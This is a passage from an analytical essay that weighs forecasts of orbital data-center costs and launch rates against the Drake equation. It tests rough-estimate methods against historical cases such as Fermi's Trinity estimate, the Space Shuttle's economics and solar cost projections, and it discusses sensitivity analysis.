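Prantzos expects the last four Drake factors to stay unknown until scientists have a good theory of how life, intelligence and technology emerge, or find them beyond Earth. He adds that after such a discovery very few people would still care about the equation.

The unmeasured inputs for orbit are different because they can be tested. SpaceX will fly a Starship upper stage until it wears out and learn how many flights it can survive. Some evidence about failures in orbit already exists. Forethought reports that Google fired protons at one of its chips and found no permanent faults up to about 20 times the radiation dose that a shielded chip would absorb in five years. One of the model's authors, replying to Forethought's readers, cited a catalog in which about 1.1% of second-generation Starlink satellites had failed three years into a five-year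 life. Neither figure is the failure rate of a rack of AI chips in space, but both make the most pessimistic guesses harder to defend.

Other inputs are unknown only to outsiders. Forethought assumed that the solar array on a new Starlink satellite has a mass of 554 kilograms and delivers 50,400 watts. A reader asked for the source, and a second reader worked out that the power was itself an estimate:

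257 m² × 1,361 W/m² × 20% efficiency × 0.721 for other losses = 50,400 W

That reader put the power at 2.5 times what Musk had claimed and could not find a source for the mass. The author replied that the power was consistent with SpaceX's specifications for a satellite moved to a sunnier orbit. Whoever is right, SpaceX can check the mass by weighing its own arrays, but nobody has comparable data on how often life begins.

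### Ranges with a floor

Sandberg and colleagues express the current uncertainty in each Drake factor in orders of magnitude. They put star formation at 0.9, the lifetime of civilizations at 8.3 and the fraction of planets with life at 200 or more. Launch cost has the widest range of any input in the table above, at about two orders of magnitude.

The range for launch cost is narrow because it is limited at both ends. The upper limit is not much more than today's price of about $1,500 per kilogram, since rockets already fly at that price. For the lower limit, Forethought estimates that a Starship burns about $900,000 of methane and oxygen per launch and needs perhaps $1.1 million of ground operations. Dividing the $2 million total by a payload of 150 tonnes gives about $13 per kilogram, or $10 if the payload reaches 200 tonnes. At 150 tonnes, the propellant alone comes to $6 per kilogram,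 so a forecast of $1 would not cover the fuel. Only this part of the lower limit is physical, and the rest is a guess about labor and equipment.

Radiators have a firmer limit, because a surface at 40°C cannot emit more than 545 watts per square meter from each side, or 1,090 from both. Forethought's published middle case is 866 watts after subtracting the heat the panel absorbs, so a better coating could raise this by at most about a quarter at that temperature. Engineers could still make the panel lighter or run it hotter.

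These limits keep the ranges narrow by Drake's standards, but the third premise still holds for cost, because the conclusion depends on a ratio of orbital to ground cost that is near one. *Crunching the numbers* gives an example. Philip Johnston, who runs Starcloud, expects satellites that deliver 70 watts per kilogram and cost less than $5 per watt, excluding chips. At 70 watts per kilogram and $5 per watt, McCalip's calculator gives a cost of $16.7 billion for a gigawatt in orbit, only 5% more than on the ground. That implies a ground cost of $15.9 billion, the same as in the July version, where the orbital cost was $51.1 billion. Changing two inputs was therefore enough to lower the ratio from 3.2 to nearly 1.

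Infrastructure forecasts need more precise inputs than the Drake equation does. Knowing the fraction of planets with life to within a factor of 100 would greatly improve the Drake equation's estimate, but comparing two data centers requires errors of no more than a few percent. A production line and a few years of flights could provide data that accurate.

### Inputs that people can change

Most of the Drake equation describes things that humans cannot alter, and no forecast changes the number of civilizations already in the galaxy. Readers of a model of orbital data centers, however, may be working on some of its inputs. Forethought's figure of $100 per kilogram is partly a prediction and partly a goal, and SpaceX can get closer to it by spending money on heat shields. A favorable forecast may even help, if it persuades investors to pay for factories. Forethought sees a strategic case for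 SpaceX to build data centers in orbit at an initial loss, because the company could secure the market before any rival has a comparable rocket.

Governments also set some of the inputs, and no experiment can reveal what regulators will decide in 2029. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American launches, has approved sites for at most 145 Starship launches a year, enough for about half a gigawatt of computing. Forethought thinks this limit would have to rise at least 35-fold, to about 5,000 launches a year, for orbit to hold a substantial share of the world's computing.

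A forecast's target can improve, unlike the facts about chemistry behind the Drake equation. But a target's current value is weaker evidence than a measurement, and the people who set it usually hope to raise money with it.

Engineers can also look for another route when one fails. The essay *Technology Forecasting: The Garden of Forking Paths* argues that pessimists fix on one scenario when a technology needs only one of many paths to work. In the Drake equation, by contrast, every fraction applies to every civilization. Orbital computing has some alternatives, such as a swarm of small satellites or a single large station, but they all need a rocket that can launch enough mass cheaply. Forethought calls Starship the only near-term vehicle that could do this. Blue Origin's New Glenn carries 45 tonnes against Starship's 150 to 200, and China's Long March 9 is not due to fly before 2030.

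### Forethought's slow and fast scenarios

Forecasts of how quickly orbit fills up bring back the pure product:

Starships × flights per Starship per year × power per flight = computing launched per year

In Forethought's slow scenario, Starship has many setbacks and becomes rapidly reusable only in mid-2030. Three factories produce 18 ships, each of which needs six days between flights. In the fast scenario, rapid reuse arrives in 2027, four factories have produced at least 48 ships by early 2028, and each ship can fly daily. The table uses the slow scenario's power per flight for both scenarios.

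| Factor | Slow | Fast | Fast ÷ slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starships | 18 | 48 | 2.7 |
| Possible flights per ship per year | 61 | 365 | 6 |
| Share of those flights that take place | 100% | 57% | 0.57 |
| **Launches per year** | **1,095** | **10,000** | **9** |
| Computing per launch | 3.65 MW | 3.65 MW | 1 |
| **Computing launched per year** | **4 GW** | **37 GW** | **9** |

Forethought counts 10,000 or more launches by a growing fleet, and 10,000 is 57% of the 17,520 launches that 48 ships would make in a year if each flew every day. Turnaround time accounts for more of the difference than the number of ships does.

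The annual rates differ only ninefold, but the scenarios also start three years apart. At the end of 2030, the fast scenario has up to 100 gigawatts running and the slow one has practically none. If both kept up these rates through 2031, the fast scenario would end that year with about 137 gigawatts and the slow one with about 4, a 34-fold difference.

The assumptions behind the scenarios allow a much wider spread. Forethought assumes that each factory builds 1 to 10 Starships every two months in the slow scenario, and 1 to 20 a month in the fast one. Both fleets equal a year's output at the low end of those ranges, which is 18 ships from three factories in the slow scenario and 48 from four in the fast one. At the high end, the same factories would build 180 and 960 ships a year. Fleet size could therefore vary by a factor of 53, from 18 to 960, and the number of possible flights by a factor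 of 320 once turnaround is included.

The slow scenario isn't a lower limit either, although Forethought offers the pair as an upper and a lower forecast. In the slow scenario, every Starship averages a six-day turnaround. SpaceX's record is nine days, set with a Falcon, which does not reuse its upper stage. If the FAA kept its present cap on launches, the fleet would launch about half a gigawatt a year, however many ships SpaceX built.

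Readers thought the fast scenario implausible. One wrote, in the discussion of Forethought's model, that 10,000 launches by 2028 assumes no obstacles to development or to expanding capacity, and not even a launch called off for weather. The industry expected the loss of its only launch pad to set Blue Origin back a full year. The same reader doubted that SpaceX could multiply its launch rate by 50 in two years with an experimental vehicle, because that rate was already exceptional. Another reader put the chance of even daily Starship launches by 2032 below 5%, and without daily launches the slow scenario would be ruled out too.

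Falcon's history supports the first objection more than the second. Forethought's figures for Falcon 9, which match its launches better than its production, rise from about 25 in 2020 to 165 in 2025, or 46% a year. If Starship started at 165 launches a year and grew at the same rate, it would reach 1,095 a year around 2030 and 10,000 around 2036. The slow scenario then looks like a fair middle guess, provided Starship can start from Falcon's current launch rate, but Starship had flown only 11 times in total by early 2026.

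The product also has no factor for chip supply. The 100 gigawatts in the fast scenario would match all that forecasters expect companies to build on the ground by 2030, and Forethought warns that chip production may run short before launches do. The Drake equation similarly has no limit on available places, so Kipping and Lewis had to add one.

Forethought admits that its timelines have "relatively few good anchors" and that it is especially uncertain about them. Other forecasters have little more evidence to work from. Giella (2026) reports in *Data centers in space* that Karen Howard of GAO expects that in the mid-2030s orbital data centers will be big enough to replace large ones on the ground. Bain & Company thinks the economics could begin to favor orbit at about the same time if launch and satellite costs fall as expected.

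### Which questions deserve the comparison

The Drake equation is a poor comparison for the question of whether orbit would be cheaper than the ground at a stated launch cost. The inputs are bounded, the largest cost is common to both options, and engineers can measure the rest, so better data would bring the models' estimates closer together.

Launch costs in 2030 are harder to estimate because they depend on a heat shield that is still unproven. Even so, the cost almost certainly lies within a range of two orders of magnitude, and each Starship flight adds evidence.

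For now, the comparison with the Drake equation holds for forecasts of how much computing will be in orbit by a given year. Several uncertain factors multiply, regulators and rivals can change some of them, and a delay in reusing the rocket delays everything after it. Once launches settle to a steady rate, the computing in orbit equals the amount launched per year times the life of a satellite, just as Drake multiplied the rate at which detectable civilizations appear by L, the length of time they remain detectable. With five-year satellites, the slow scenario would sustain 20 gigawatts and the fast one about 180. The satellite lifetime is one of the firmer inputs. The launch rate is less certain, but should become easier to estimate once Starships fly on a regular schedule.

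The comparison fits best for estimates of how much computing will eventually be in space. Forethought notes that orbital computing could grow to nine orders of magnitude above the ceiling on Earth. That figure is an upper limit, like a Drake fraction set to 1, and doesn't indicate how much of that capacity anyone will use.

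## How rough estimates have fared when they could be checked

Nobody will know for years how much computing SpaceX can put in orbit. Other rough estimates are old enough to check, including guesses that psychologists collected in experiments and the economic case for the Space Shuttle.

### Estimating a quantity in parts

Back-of-envelope models depend on the idea that people estimate a quantity better by splitting it into parts. Psychologists test this by asking some people to estimate a quantity directly and others to estimate parts that multiply to give it. They score each answer by its error ratio, which is the estimate divided by the true value, or the reverse, whichever is larger. A perfect answer scores 1, and an answer ten times too high or too low scores 10.

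Donald MacGregor, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic ran such a test in 1988 with 16 problems, including the value of the cars that Americans import in a year. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) later compared the hardest and easiest of those problems. The six hardest had answers of more than seven digits and drew widely different guesses, and splitting them into parts cut the median error ratio from 99.3 to 3.0. The five easiest, such as the number of physicians, had smaller answers on which people roughly agreed, and splitting them raised the median error ratio from 1.8 to 2.3. In an earlier experiment with 151 people, which Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) described in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, splitting the three hardest problems cut the error ratio from 18.0 to 5.7.

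MacGregor and Armstrong then ran their own experiment. They recruited 280 people through a university newspaper, randomly assigned them to one method or the other, and collected 1,078 estimates.

| Quantity | True value | Error ratio, direct | Error ratio, in parts | Effect of splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 | 50 times better |
| Area of the US, square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 | 20 times better |
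| World wheat harvest, bushels | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 | 6.6 times better |
| Men's pants made per year, pairs | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 | 1.7 times better |
| Athletic shoes made per year, pairs | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 | 1.3 times better |
| Circulation of TV Guide | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 | 1.4 times worse |
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.3 times better |
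| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.1 times worse |
| Bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 | 1.9 times worse |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 | 9.6 times worse |

For the six large quantities, splitting the estimate into parts reduced the error by a median factor of about 4, although only the top three rows of the table are statistically significant. MacGregor and Armstrong describe this result as roughly a 20-fold improvement because they subtracted one error ratio from the other, whereas the table divides them. For the four small quantities, splitting made the typical answer about 1.5 times worse.

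The question about Argentine immigrants shows how splitting an estimate into parts can fail. The middle half of the direct guesses ran from 2,000 to 20,000, which includes the true value. The middle half of the answers built from parts ran from 4,000 to 550,000. One of the parts was the population of the United States, which people typically got wrong by a factor of two. Each part was about as hard to guess as the answer itself, and the errors did not cancel.

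The estimates of car accidents showed the opposite. The middle half of the direct guesses lay between 100,000 and 1.5 million, so people agreed fairly well on a number that was far too low. When people estimated in parts, their guesses varied more, from 1.2 million to 63 million, but were centered roughly on the right value, so agreement among forecasters was a poor guide to their accuracy.

Splitting a question into parts got rid of enormous errors but didn't make people's estimates precise. People who guessed directly expected 39% of their answers to be within 10% of the truth, but 11% were. Those who split the question expected 33% to be that close, but 9% were.

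The researchers had also worked out how to split each problem into parts, which an author modeling an unbuilt system must do alone. Lichtenstein, MacGregor and Slovic (1989), in *Creating Algorithms as an Aid to Judgment*, trained people to do this themselves. People could learn to break problems down usefully, but a wrong belief about one fact could seriously bias the result.

### Groups and language models

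The newest experiments with people find a smaller benefit. In *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2026) put 500 people into groups of four and asked them to agree on answers in a chatroom. One question was how many steps the staircase inside the Buenos Aires Obelisk has. One group reasoned that the monument was like a building of 20 floors with 10 to 15 steps each, and settled on 250, when the true number is 206. Groups that used this kind of reasoning more often tended to have lower errors, but the correlation was only −0.20, so the reasoning accounted for about 4% of the variation in error.

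They then told half of 60 new groups to split the problem and the other half to combine their members' first guesses. Splitting reduced the error by 0.26 standard deviations. If the errors follow a bell curve, a random group that split the problem would beat a random group that combined guesses about 57% of the time. ScienceAlert reported that the groups told to split the problem "consistently produced more accurate answers", which overstates an effect of that size.

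In a third experiment, 160 people were told to split problems, half of them working alone and half in groups. Errors fell by 0.69 standard deviations for those in groups and by 0.28 for those working alone. On questions that people simply answered twice, errors fell by less than 0.1. Nobody spent the extra time without being told to split the problem, so part of the gain may come from thinking for longer.

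In a similar test with a language model, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had Google's Gemini 3 Pro forecast 500 events with and without the help of three to five smaller questions about each. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The smaller questions improved the score from 0.141 to 0.132.

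Bosse and colleagues call this significant, although the version with smaller questions scored better in 94.4% of their resampled data sets, just short of the usual threshold. The smaller questions also brought extra research, some of it two days newer, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of splitting the questions. The forecasts improved because their probabilities better matched how often events happened, but they became slightly worse at separating likely events from unlikely ones.

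No comparably sound test shows whether splitting a Fermi question into parts helps language models, but their errors resemble people's. The small models that Fortuna and Bertalanič tested came within half an order of magnitude on 12 to 34% of questions and missed by more than a factor of 100 on 30 to 63%. All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, switching near 2 million. Their fitted trends imply that they would underestimate a quantity 10,000 times larger than that by a factor of 7 to 80. People guessing the number of car accidents also overestimated small numbers and underestimated large ones. Language models, like people, also give ranges that are too narrow. In *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025), ranges that should have contained the true value 99% of the time contained it about 65% of the time.

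### Fermi's scraps of paper

Fermi made the most famous estimate of this kind on July 16, 1945, at the Trinity test, the first nuclear explosion. He stood about ten miles away and dropped small pieces of paper as the blast wave passed. The wave carried them about 2.5 meters, and from that he estimated that the blast was equal to 10,000 tons of TNT.

*A New Assessment Statement for the Trinity Nuclear Test, 75 Years Later* (Selby, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) puts the yield at 24.8 kilotons, give or take 2, so Fermi's estimate was too low by a factor of about 2.5. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021) gives a factor of 2, which fits the older official value of 21 kilotons.

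Fermi never explained how he got from meters to kilotons. Katz (2021), in *Fermi at Trinity*, reconstructed a likely route. Near the explosion's base camp, the part of the wave that pushed outward was about 500 meters thick and moved at the speed of sound, 340 meters per second. Air that speeds up suddenly and then slows steadily has a peak speed of

2 × 2.5 m × 340 m/s ÷ 500 m = 3.4 m/s

Katz then calculated the energy of a half-sphere of air moving like that ten miles from the explosion, which comes to 1.5 kilotons. Most of a bomb's energy has gone into heat by the time the wave travels that far. A formula that Los Alamos scientists already had puts the remaining share at about 15%:

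1.5 ÷ 0.15 = 10 kilotons

The distance the paper moved was only one of the inputs, and the 15% share mattered just as much. An early computer calculation put that share at 1.6%, which would have given about 90 kilotons. The answer also depends on the square of the distance. An official history of Los Alamos gives the distance as 2.5 feet instead of 2.5 meters, and the same method would then give less than 1 kiloton.

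Fermi's estimate was good because he either knew the physics of blast waves or chose well between two theories of them. It also answered the main question that morning, which was whether the test had succeeded. Some of the bomb's energy escaped as radiation and did not move the paper, so 10 kilotons was a lower limit, and Katz notes that it was high enough to call the test a success.

The yield used to check his estimate took decades to settle. *Reinvestigation of the Yield of the Trinity Device* (2026) describes an estimate of 13 kilotons from radioactive cesium in trinitite, the glass that the explosion made from desert sand. That estimate required assuming that 1% of the bomb's radioactive products fell evenly over 3.8 square kilometers, which is a rough guess. Selby and colleagues did not need that assumption because they measured other elements that condense from the fireball in much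 the same way as plutonium.

### The Space Shuttle

Fermi could check his physics against one explosion, whereas the Shuttle's planners had to predict the economics of a reusable spacecraft that nobody had built. Their forecast is therefore the closest precedent for Starship.

Klaus Heiss and the economist Oskar Morgenstern directed an economic study of the Space Shuttle that NASA commissioned from the consultancy Mathematica. They published a first report in May 1971 and updated it in *Economic Analysis of the Space Shuttle System* (1972). They compared the cost of the American space program with a Shuttle and with single-use rockets. Developing a fully reusable Shuttle, with its vehicles, launch sites and a "space tug" to reach higher orbits, would cost $12.8 billion in 1970 prices. With future savings discounted at 10% a year, the savings would cover this cost if the Shuttle flew about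 500 times between 1978 and 1990. At 850 flights, they would cover $20 billion.

The 1971 report assumed 736 flights over those 13 years, or 57 a year. Then the White House budget office limited what NASA could spend. Heppenheimer (1999), in *The Space Shuttle Decision*, describes how NASA and its contractors turned to designs that threw away a fuel tank on every flight, accepting a higher cost per launch to reduce initial spending. Heiss and Morgenstern put the average up-front cost of such designs at $7.5 billion. They also cut the assumed number of flights to 514 between 1979 and 1990, or 43 a year, with a possible 624. When GAO reviewed NASA's estimates in 1973, the assumed number was 581. A NASA publication, *More, Better, Cheaper*, still projected more than fifty flights a year.

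NASA's 1972 announcement, *Space Shuttle*, promised a complete working system before 1980, but the Shuttle first flew in April 1981. By the end of 1990 it had flown 38 times, so even the reduced forecast of 514 flights was 13.5 times the actual number. Its busiest year was 1985, with nine flights. The loss of Challenger in January 1986 grounded the fleet for more than two and a half years, but the Shuttle had flown only 23 times by the end of 1985. It had flown 135 times when NASA retired it in 2011.

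Estimates of the cost per flight rose as the design became more definite, but never came close to the real figure.

| Source | Cost per flight, prices of about 1970 |
|---|---|
| NASA goal, 1969 | $1 million to $2.5 million |
| Grumman, a contractor, 1971 | $4.2 million |
| NASA, 1972 | $10.5 million |
| Actual average, 1982 to 2010 | About $220 million |

The 1969 goal comes from an earlier chapter of Heppenheimer's history, on the National Space Society's site. The last row converts a figure of $1.2 billion in 2010 prices, which Roger Pielke and Radford Byerly published in *Nature* in 2011. Grumman estimated $4.29 million per flight for the fully reusable design and $4.22 million for the one with throwaway tanks. These estimates looked precise enough to distinguish designs less than 2% apart, but both were too low by a factor of about 50.

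Most of the error in NASA's 1972 figure came from the flight rate. The Shuttle needed a large permanent workforce and its own launch facilities, however often it flew. If all its annual costs were fixed, which somewhat exaggerates the effect, spreading them over 43 flights a year instead of the actual 4.5 would have lowered the cost per flight from $220 million to about $23 million. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21. The flight rate would account for a factor of 9.5, and everything else for the remaining factor of 2.2. NASA exceeded its estimate of the development cost, on which officials had spent so much effort, by only about 15%, according to the board that investigated the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003.

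The time technicians needed to prepare a used Shuttle to fly again turned out to limit how often it flew. Heiss and Morgenstern had some basis for their rate of 43 flights a year, which may have looked cautious because the United States had launched the equivalent of 61 Shuttle flights a year between 1964 and 1969. But those launches used rockets that flew only once, so the record couldn't show how long it would take to prepare a spacecraft for another flight.

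Heiss and Morgenstern tested their result with discount rates of 5, 10 and 15%, and concluded that the choice of rate could matter more than uncertainty about costs. They also tested between 450 and 900 flights. The actual number was 38, less than a tenth of the lowest they tried. If the savings kept shrinking at the same rate below 500 flights, 38 flights would have justified about $3.3 billion of up-front spending, less than half of the $7.5 billion.

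The estimate also assumed that the largest savings would come from satellites, which the Shuttle would bring back for repair at 30 to 40% of the cost of new ones. But NASA never built the tug that would have fetched them from high orbits, and astronauts retrieved only a handful.

*The Space Shuttle Decision Revisited* (2011), a blog post, calls the economic case "a pack of lies" and alleges that planners knew the Shuttle could not reach even the 25 or so flights a year it needed to break even. Given the launch record of the 1960s, planners could plausibly have made an honest mistake about demand. But NASA needed a high flight rate to justify the project to the budget office, so it had little reason to ask whether the ground crews could keep up.

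### Solar panels, where the forecasts were too gloomy

Forecasters have also been badly wrong in the other direction. In *Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition* (2022), Rupert Way, Matthew Ives, Penny Mealy and Doyne Farmer collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections came from large models of energy and the economy. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, and no projection was as high as 6%. The cost actually fell by 15% a year.

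| Annual fall in cost | Cost after ten years, as a share of the start | Compared with the actual cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6%, the average projection | 77% | 3.9 times too high |
| 6%, above every projection | 54% | 2.7 times too high |
| 10%, the trend in panel prices since 1980 | 35% | 1.8 times too high |
| 15%, what happened | 20% | Correct |

Someone who had ignored the models and extended the previous thirty years' trend in solar prices would have been wrong by less than a factor of two. Way and colleagues blame the models' poor record partly on limits that the modelers had added by judgment. Some models set a minimum cost for solar power or a maximum rate at which it could spread, and real costs then fell below several of the minimums.

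Farmer and François Lafond had tested simple extrapolation in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016). They took price records for 53 technologies, made forecasts from the earlier part of each record and checked them against the later part. This also showed how large the errors should be. Suppose the logarithm of a price changes by the same average amount every year, with random variation of standard deviation *σ*. If a forecaster estimates that average from *m* years of data and looks *τ* years ahead, the variance of the error is

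σ² × (τ + τ² ÷ m)

The first term accounts for future surprises and the second for uncertainty about the true trend. With a yearly variation of 15%, a ten-year forecast based on 30 years of data has a 90% range of a factor of 2.5 either way. With only five years of data, the factor grows to 3.9. The formula assumes that the trend itself doesn't change, so the range should be wider still for a new technology.

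Solar power is also a favorable example, because people remember it for having become cheap. Nuclear power has decades of data too, but its costs have not fallen in the same way. The success of extrapolation supports forecasting from a technology's own record, not assuming that any new technology will follow solar's path. A fully reusable Starship doesn't have such a record yet. Solar arrays for satellites are a better candidate, since SpaceX already makes them in large numbers and could measure how their cost changes.

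### Starship's forecasts so far

Starship does have a record of forecasts. Several of Musk's are now old enough to compare with what SpaceX had achieved by early 2026.

| Date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | Cargo ships land on Mars in 2022, and people follow in 2024 | None had flown to Mars |
| September 2019 | Starship reaches orbit within six months | It first came close to orbital speed in March 2024 |
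| February 2022 | A flight costs less than $10 million within two or three years | No upper stage had flown twice |

The second forecast predicted six months, but it took four and a half years. The third can't come true until SpaceX reuses both stages many times. By Forethought's figures, a launch would still cost about $14 million if both stages flew ten times.

These forecasts were all too optimistic, but SpaceX has often done what Musk described, only later. It caught a returning Starship booster with its launch tower in October 2024, and its Falcon boosters now fly dozens of times, which many people in the industry once doubted was possible. The record is therefore a good reason to move Musk's dates back, but a weaker reason to reject the eventual goal.

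Late delivery is common well beyond SpaceX. Bosse and colleagues noticed that, in their set of 1,499 forecasting questions, plans announced by large institutions almost never happened within three months. They had mainly governments in mind, and three months is short, so we can't use this finding to calculate how late a rocket program will be. But it is a reason to treat an announced date as the earliest plausible one.

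### Cost overruns and the choice of reference class

A forecaster can look at the results of similar projects, called a reference class, instead of examining a project's inputs. Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish scholar of large projects, has collected data on more than 16,000 of them. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), written with Dan Gardner, the co-author of *Superforecasting*, he reports that only 8.5% met their targets for both cost and schedule, and only 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits.

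Cost overruns vary widely by type of project. They are measured by comparing the final cost, adjusted for inflation, with the estimate at the time of the decision to build.

| Type of project | Average overrun | Share that overran by 50% or more | Average overrun among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 120% | 55% | 204% |
| Information technology | 73% | 18% | 447% |
| Buildings | 62% | 39% | 206% |
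| Aerospace | 60% | 42% | 119% |
| Rail | 39% | 28% | 116% |
| Roads | 16% | 11% | 102% |
| Wind power | 13% | 7% | 97% |
| Solar power | 1% | 2% | 50% |

Average overruns can hide wide variation between projects. Most information technology projects stay well below a 50% overrun, but nearly one in five exceeds that level, and those cost more than five times the estimate on average. Flyvbjerg attributes the low overruns in solar and wind to their many identical parts, which let builders learn from each one. A nuclear plant is closer to a single custom object that nobody can test until it is finished.

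Orbital data centers fit several of these classes. They are aerospace projects, they consist largely of computers, and SpaceX would build them as thousands of identical satellites covered in solar panels. Forethought's middle case, in which orbital data centers are 5% cheaper than those on the ground, shows how much the choice of class matters. The table adds an average overrun to every cost except that of the chips.

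| Overrun added to orbit | Overrun added to the ground | Orbit compared with the ground |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, as for solar power | None | 5% cheaper |
| 60%, as for aerospace | None | 10% more expensive |
| 60%, as for aerospace | 62%, as for buildings | 7% cheaper |

A modeler could tune a forecast by choosing the class, just as by choosing an input. The middle row seems the most reasonable of the three, since companies regularly build data centers on the ground and should know what they cost. But the aerospace average comes from projects that were mostly unlike a satellite production line.

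Flyvbjerg's data also start from a later stage than most speculative forecasts. Each project had won approval on the basis of a design and a budget, and each was finished, since a canceled project has no final cost. An estimate for a system without a finished design will probably be less reliable than the estimates for those projects.

A construction overrun also doesn't measure how well the finished system works. If a planner in 1972 had added the average aerospace overrun to the Shuttle's budget, it would have more than covered the 15% overrun in development. But the same adjustment would have raised the expected cost of a flight only from $10.5 million to about $17 million, and the actual cost was $220 million. To predict that, the planner would have needed records of how often reusable spacecraft fly, and there were none.

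## How to judge whether a model is informative

The Shuttle's planners had no records of how often a reusable spacecraft could fly, and their model failed as a forecast. It could still have helped them see what to measure. It showed that the Shuttle would pay for itself only if it flew about 500 times in 13 years, so the planners needed to know how quickly technicians could prepare a used Shuttle for its next flight.

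A model is informative if its output should narrow or shift a reasonable person's range of belief. Someone who would have guessed that Chicago has between 10 and 10,000 piano tuners can narrow that to between 15 and 1,500 after following NASA's calculation. Sandberg and colleagues' ranges for the Drake equation hardly narrow anything, but they should change the mind of a person who thought an empty galaxy was practically impossible. Whether a model is informative depends on the question as well as the reader. People can learn from Forethought's model that launch costs matter more than radiators, even if they can't use it to determine which kind of data center will be cheaper.

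### Letting a critic choose the inputs

A simple check is to give the model to a critic who wants the opposite answer. The critic may change any input, but must justify each new value with a reason that a neutral reader would accept.

Turyshev concluded that orbit is far too expensive at today's launch price. With his inputs, launching a kilowatt of computing costs 40 × $3,360, or $134,400, and the infrastructure on the ground costs at most $40,000. A critic could use BCG's mass of 20 kilograms per kilowatt, Forethought's launch price of $1,500 per kilogram and the independent model's $8,000 for building the satellite:

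20 × $1,500 + $8,000 = $38,000

Orbit is now cheaper by $2,000. But to get this result, the critic needed three favorable values at once and the top of Turyshev's range for the ground, and left out communications, operations and failed chips. Adding only Forethought's allowance for failed chips raises the total to $52,400. Turyshev's conclusion therefore still holds, though by a much smaller margin than his own inputs suggested. In contrast, a critic can reverse Forethought's 5% advantage for orbit by changing one input.

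Critics can also accept a model's cost estimate and reach the opposite conclusion by comparing it with a different alternative. pv magazine's *Space-based solar could be competitive by 2040, UK government finds* (2026) describes a study that estimates electricity from small solar plants in orbit would cost £0.087 to £0.129 per kilowatt-hour in 2040. That is about $0.12 to $0.18, at least twice the top of NASA's range for power on the ground in 2050. The British study still finds that space solar could compete with nuclear and tidal power, which can be true only if those cost far more than NASA expects ground power to cost.

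### Changing inputs one at a time or all together

Another test is how much of a model's spread comes from inputs that nobody has measured. With Sandberg and colleagues' ranges, and assuming that life starts on every suitable planet, the factors for intelligence, detectability and longevity account for 93% of the variance in the logarithm of N, and the three astronomical factors for the other 7%.

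Those shares are easy to calculate for a pure product. In models that mix sums and products, many people test one input at a time, keeping the others at their best guesses. In *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, the statisticians Saltelli and Annoni (2010) gave a geometric argument against this. Picture the ranges of three inputs as the sides of a cube, with the best guesses at the center. Moving one input at a time reaches the middle of each face but never a corner, where several inputs are extreme at once. Every point tested lies within the largest sphere that fits inside the cube, and the sphere's share of the volume shrinks quickly as inputs are added:

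| Number of inputs | Share of the space inside the sphere |
|---|---|
| 2 | 79% |
| 3 | 52% |
| 7 | 3.7% |
| 10 | 0.25% |

The argument slightly overstates the problem because it treats volume as probability. If the true values probably lie near the best guesses and the errors are independent, the true values are unlikely to fall in the corners. One-at-a-time tests also work for models that only add their inputs, since each input then has the same effect whatever the others are, but few models are that simple. In *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) reviewed 280 highly cited papers and could confirm that the model was linear in fewer than a tenth of them. About a third nevertheless varied one input at a time.

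NASA's study of solar power from space shows how much it can matter to change several inputs together. According to NASA's slides, the best single changes lowered the cost of the two designs to $0.20 and $0.45 per kilowatt-hour, still at least four times the top of the range for power generated on the ground. Changing several inputs together lowered the cheaper design's cost to $0.03, which made it competitive. Rodgers and colleagues also tested less favorable inputs, which Mankins overlooked when he complained that the tests were one-sided. Using more of today's costs and capabilities multiplied the cheaper design's cost by 5.3, to about $3.20. Its cost therefore ranged from about $0.03 to $3.20 when several inputs changed together, a factor of more than 100.

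To see where the extra spread comes from, suppose a satellite needs either 20 or 80 kilograms per kilowatt, and launching a kilogram costs either $100 or $1,500. The table gives the launch cost per kilowatt.

| | $100 per kg | $1,500 per kg |
|---|---|---|
| **20 kg per kW** | $2,000 | $30,000 |
| **80 kg per kW** | $8,000 | $120,000 |

The higher mass alone adds $6,000 to the initial $2,000, and the higher launch price alone adds $28,000. Together they add $118,000, which is $84,000 more than the sum of their separate effects, because each extra kilogram also costs more to launch. Statisticians call this $84,000 an interaction.

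An input's first-order Sobol' index is the share of the output's variance that would disappear, on average, if the input's true value were known. If all four cases in the table are equally likely, the first-order index is 55% for launch price and 26% for mass, and the interaction between them accounts for the remaining 19%. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) recommends the "total index" as a summary of each input's contribution. The total index is the first-order index plus the share from every interaction involving that input, which gives 74% for launch price and 45% for mass. These add up to more than 100% because both include the same interaction.

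The shares also depend on the scale. On a log scale the two effects add without interacting, and launch price accounts for 79% of the variance. The log-scale figures are better for comparing ratios, and the earlier ones for comparing dollar amounts.

Large simulations can take too long to run thousands of times, so *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) describes testing a faster approximation of the model instead. Back-of-envelope models can be tested directly, because a laptop can run millions of input combinations in seconds. *sensobol* (2021), a guide to software for these calculations, suggests that some modelers avoid joint tests because of their "destructive honesty". The tests may show that the true range is too wide to support any policy, but that result is still worth publishing.

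### Checking known cases and other structures

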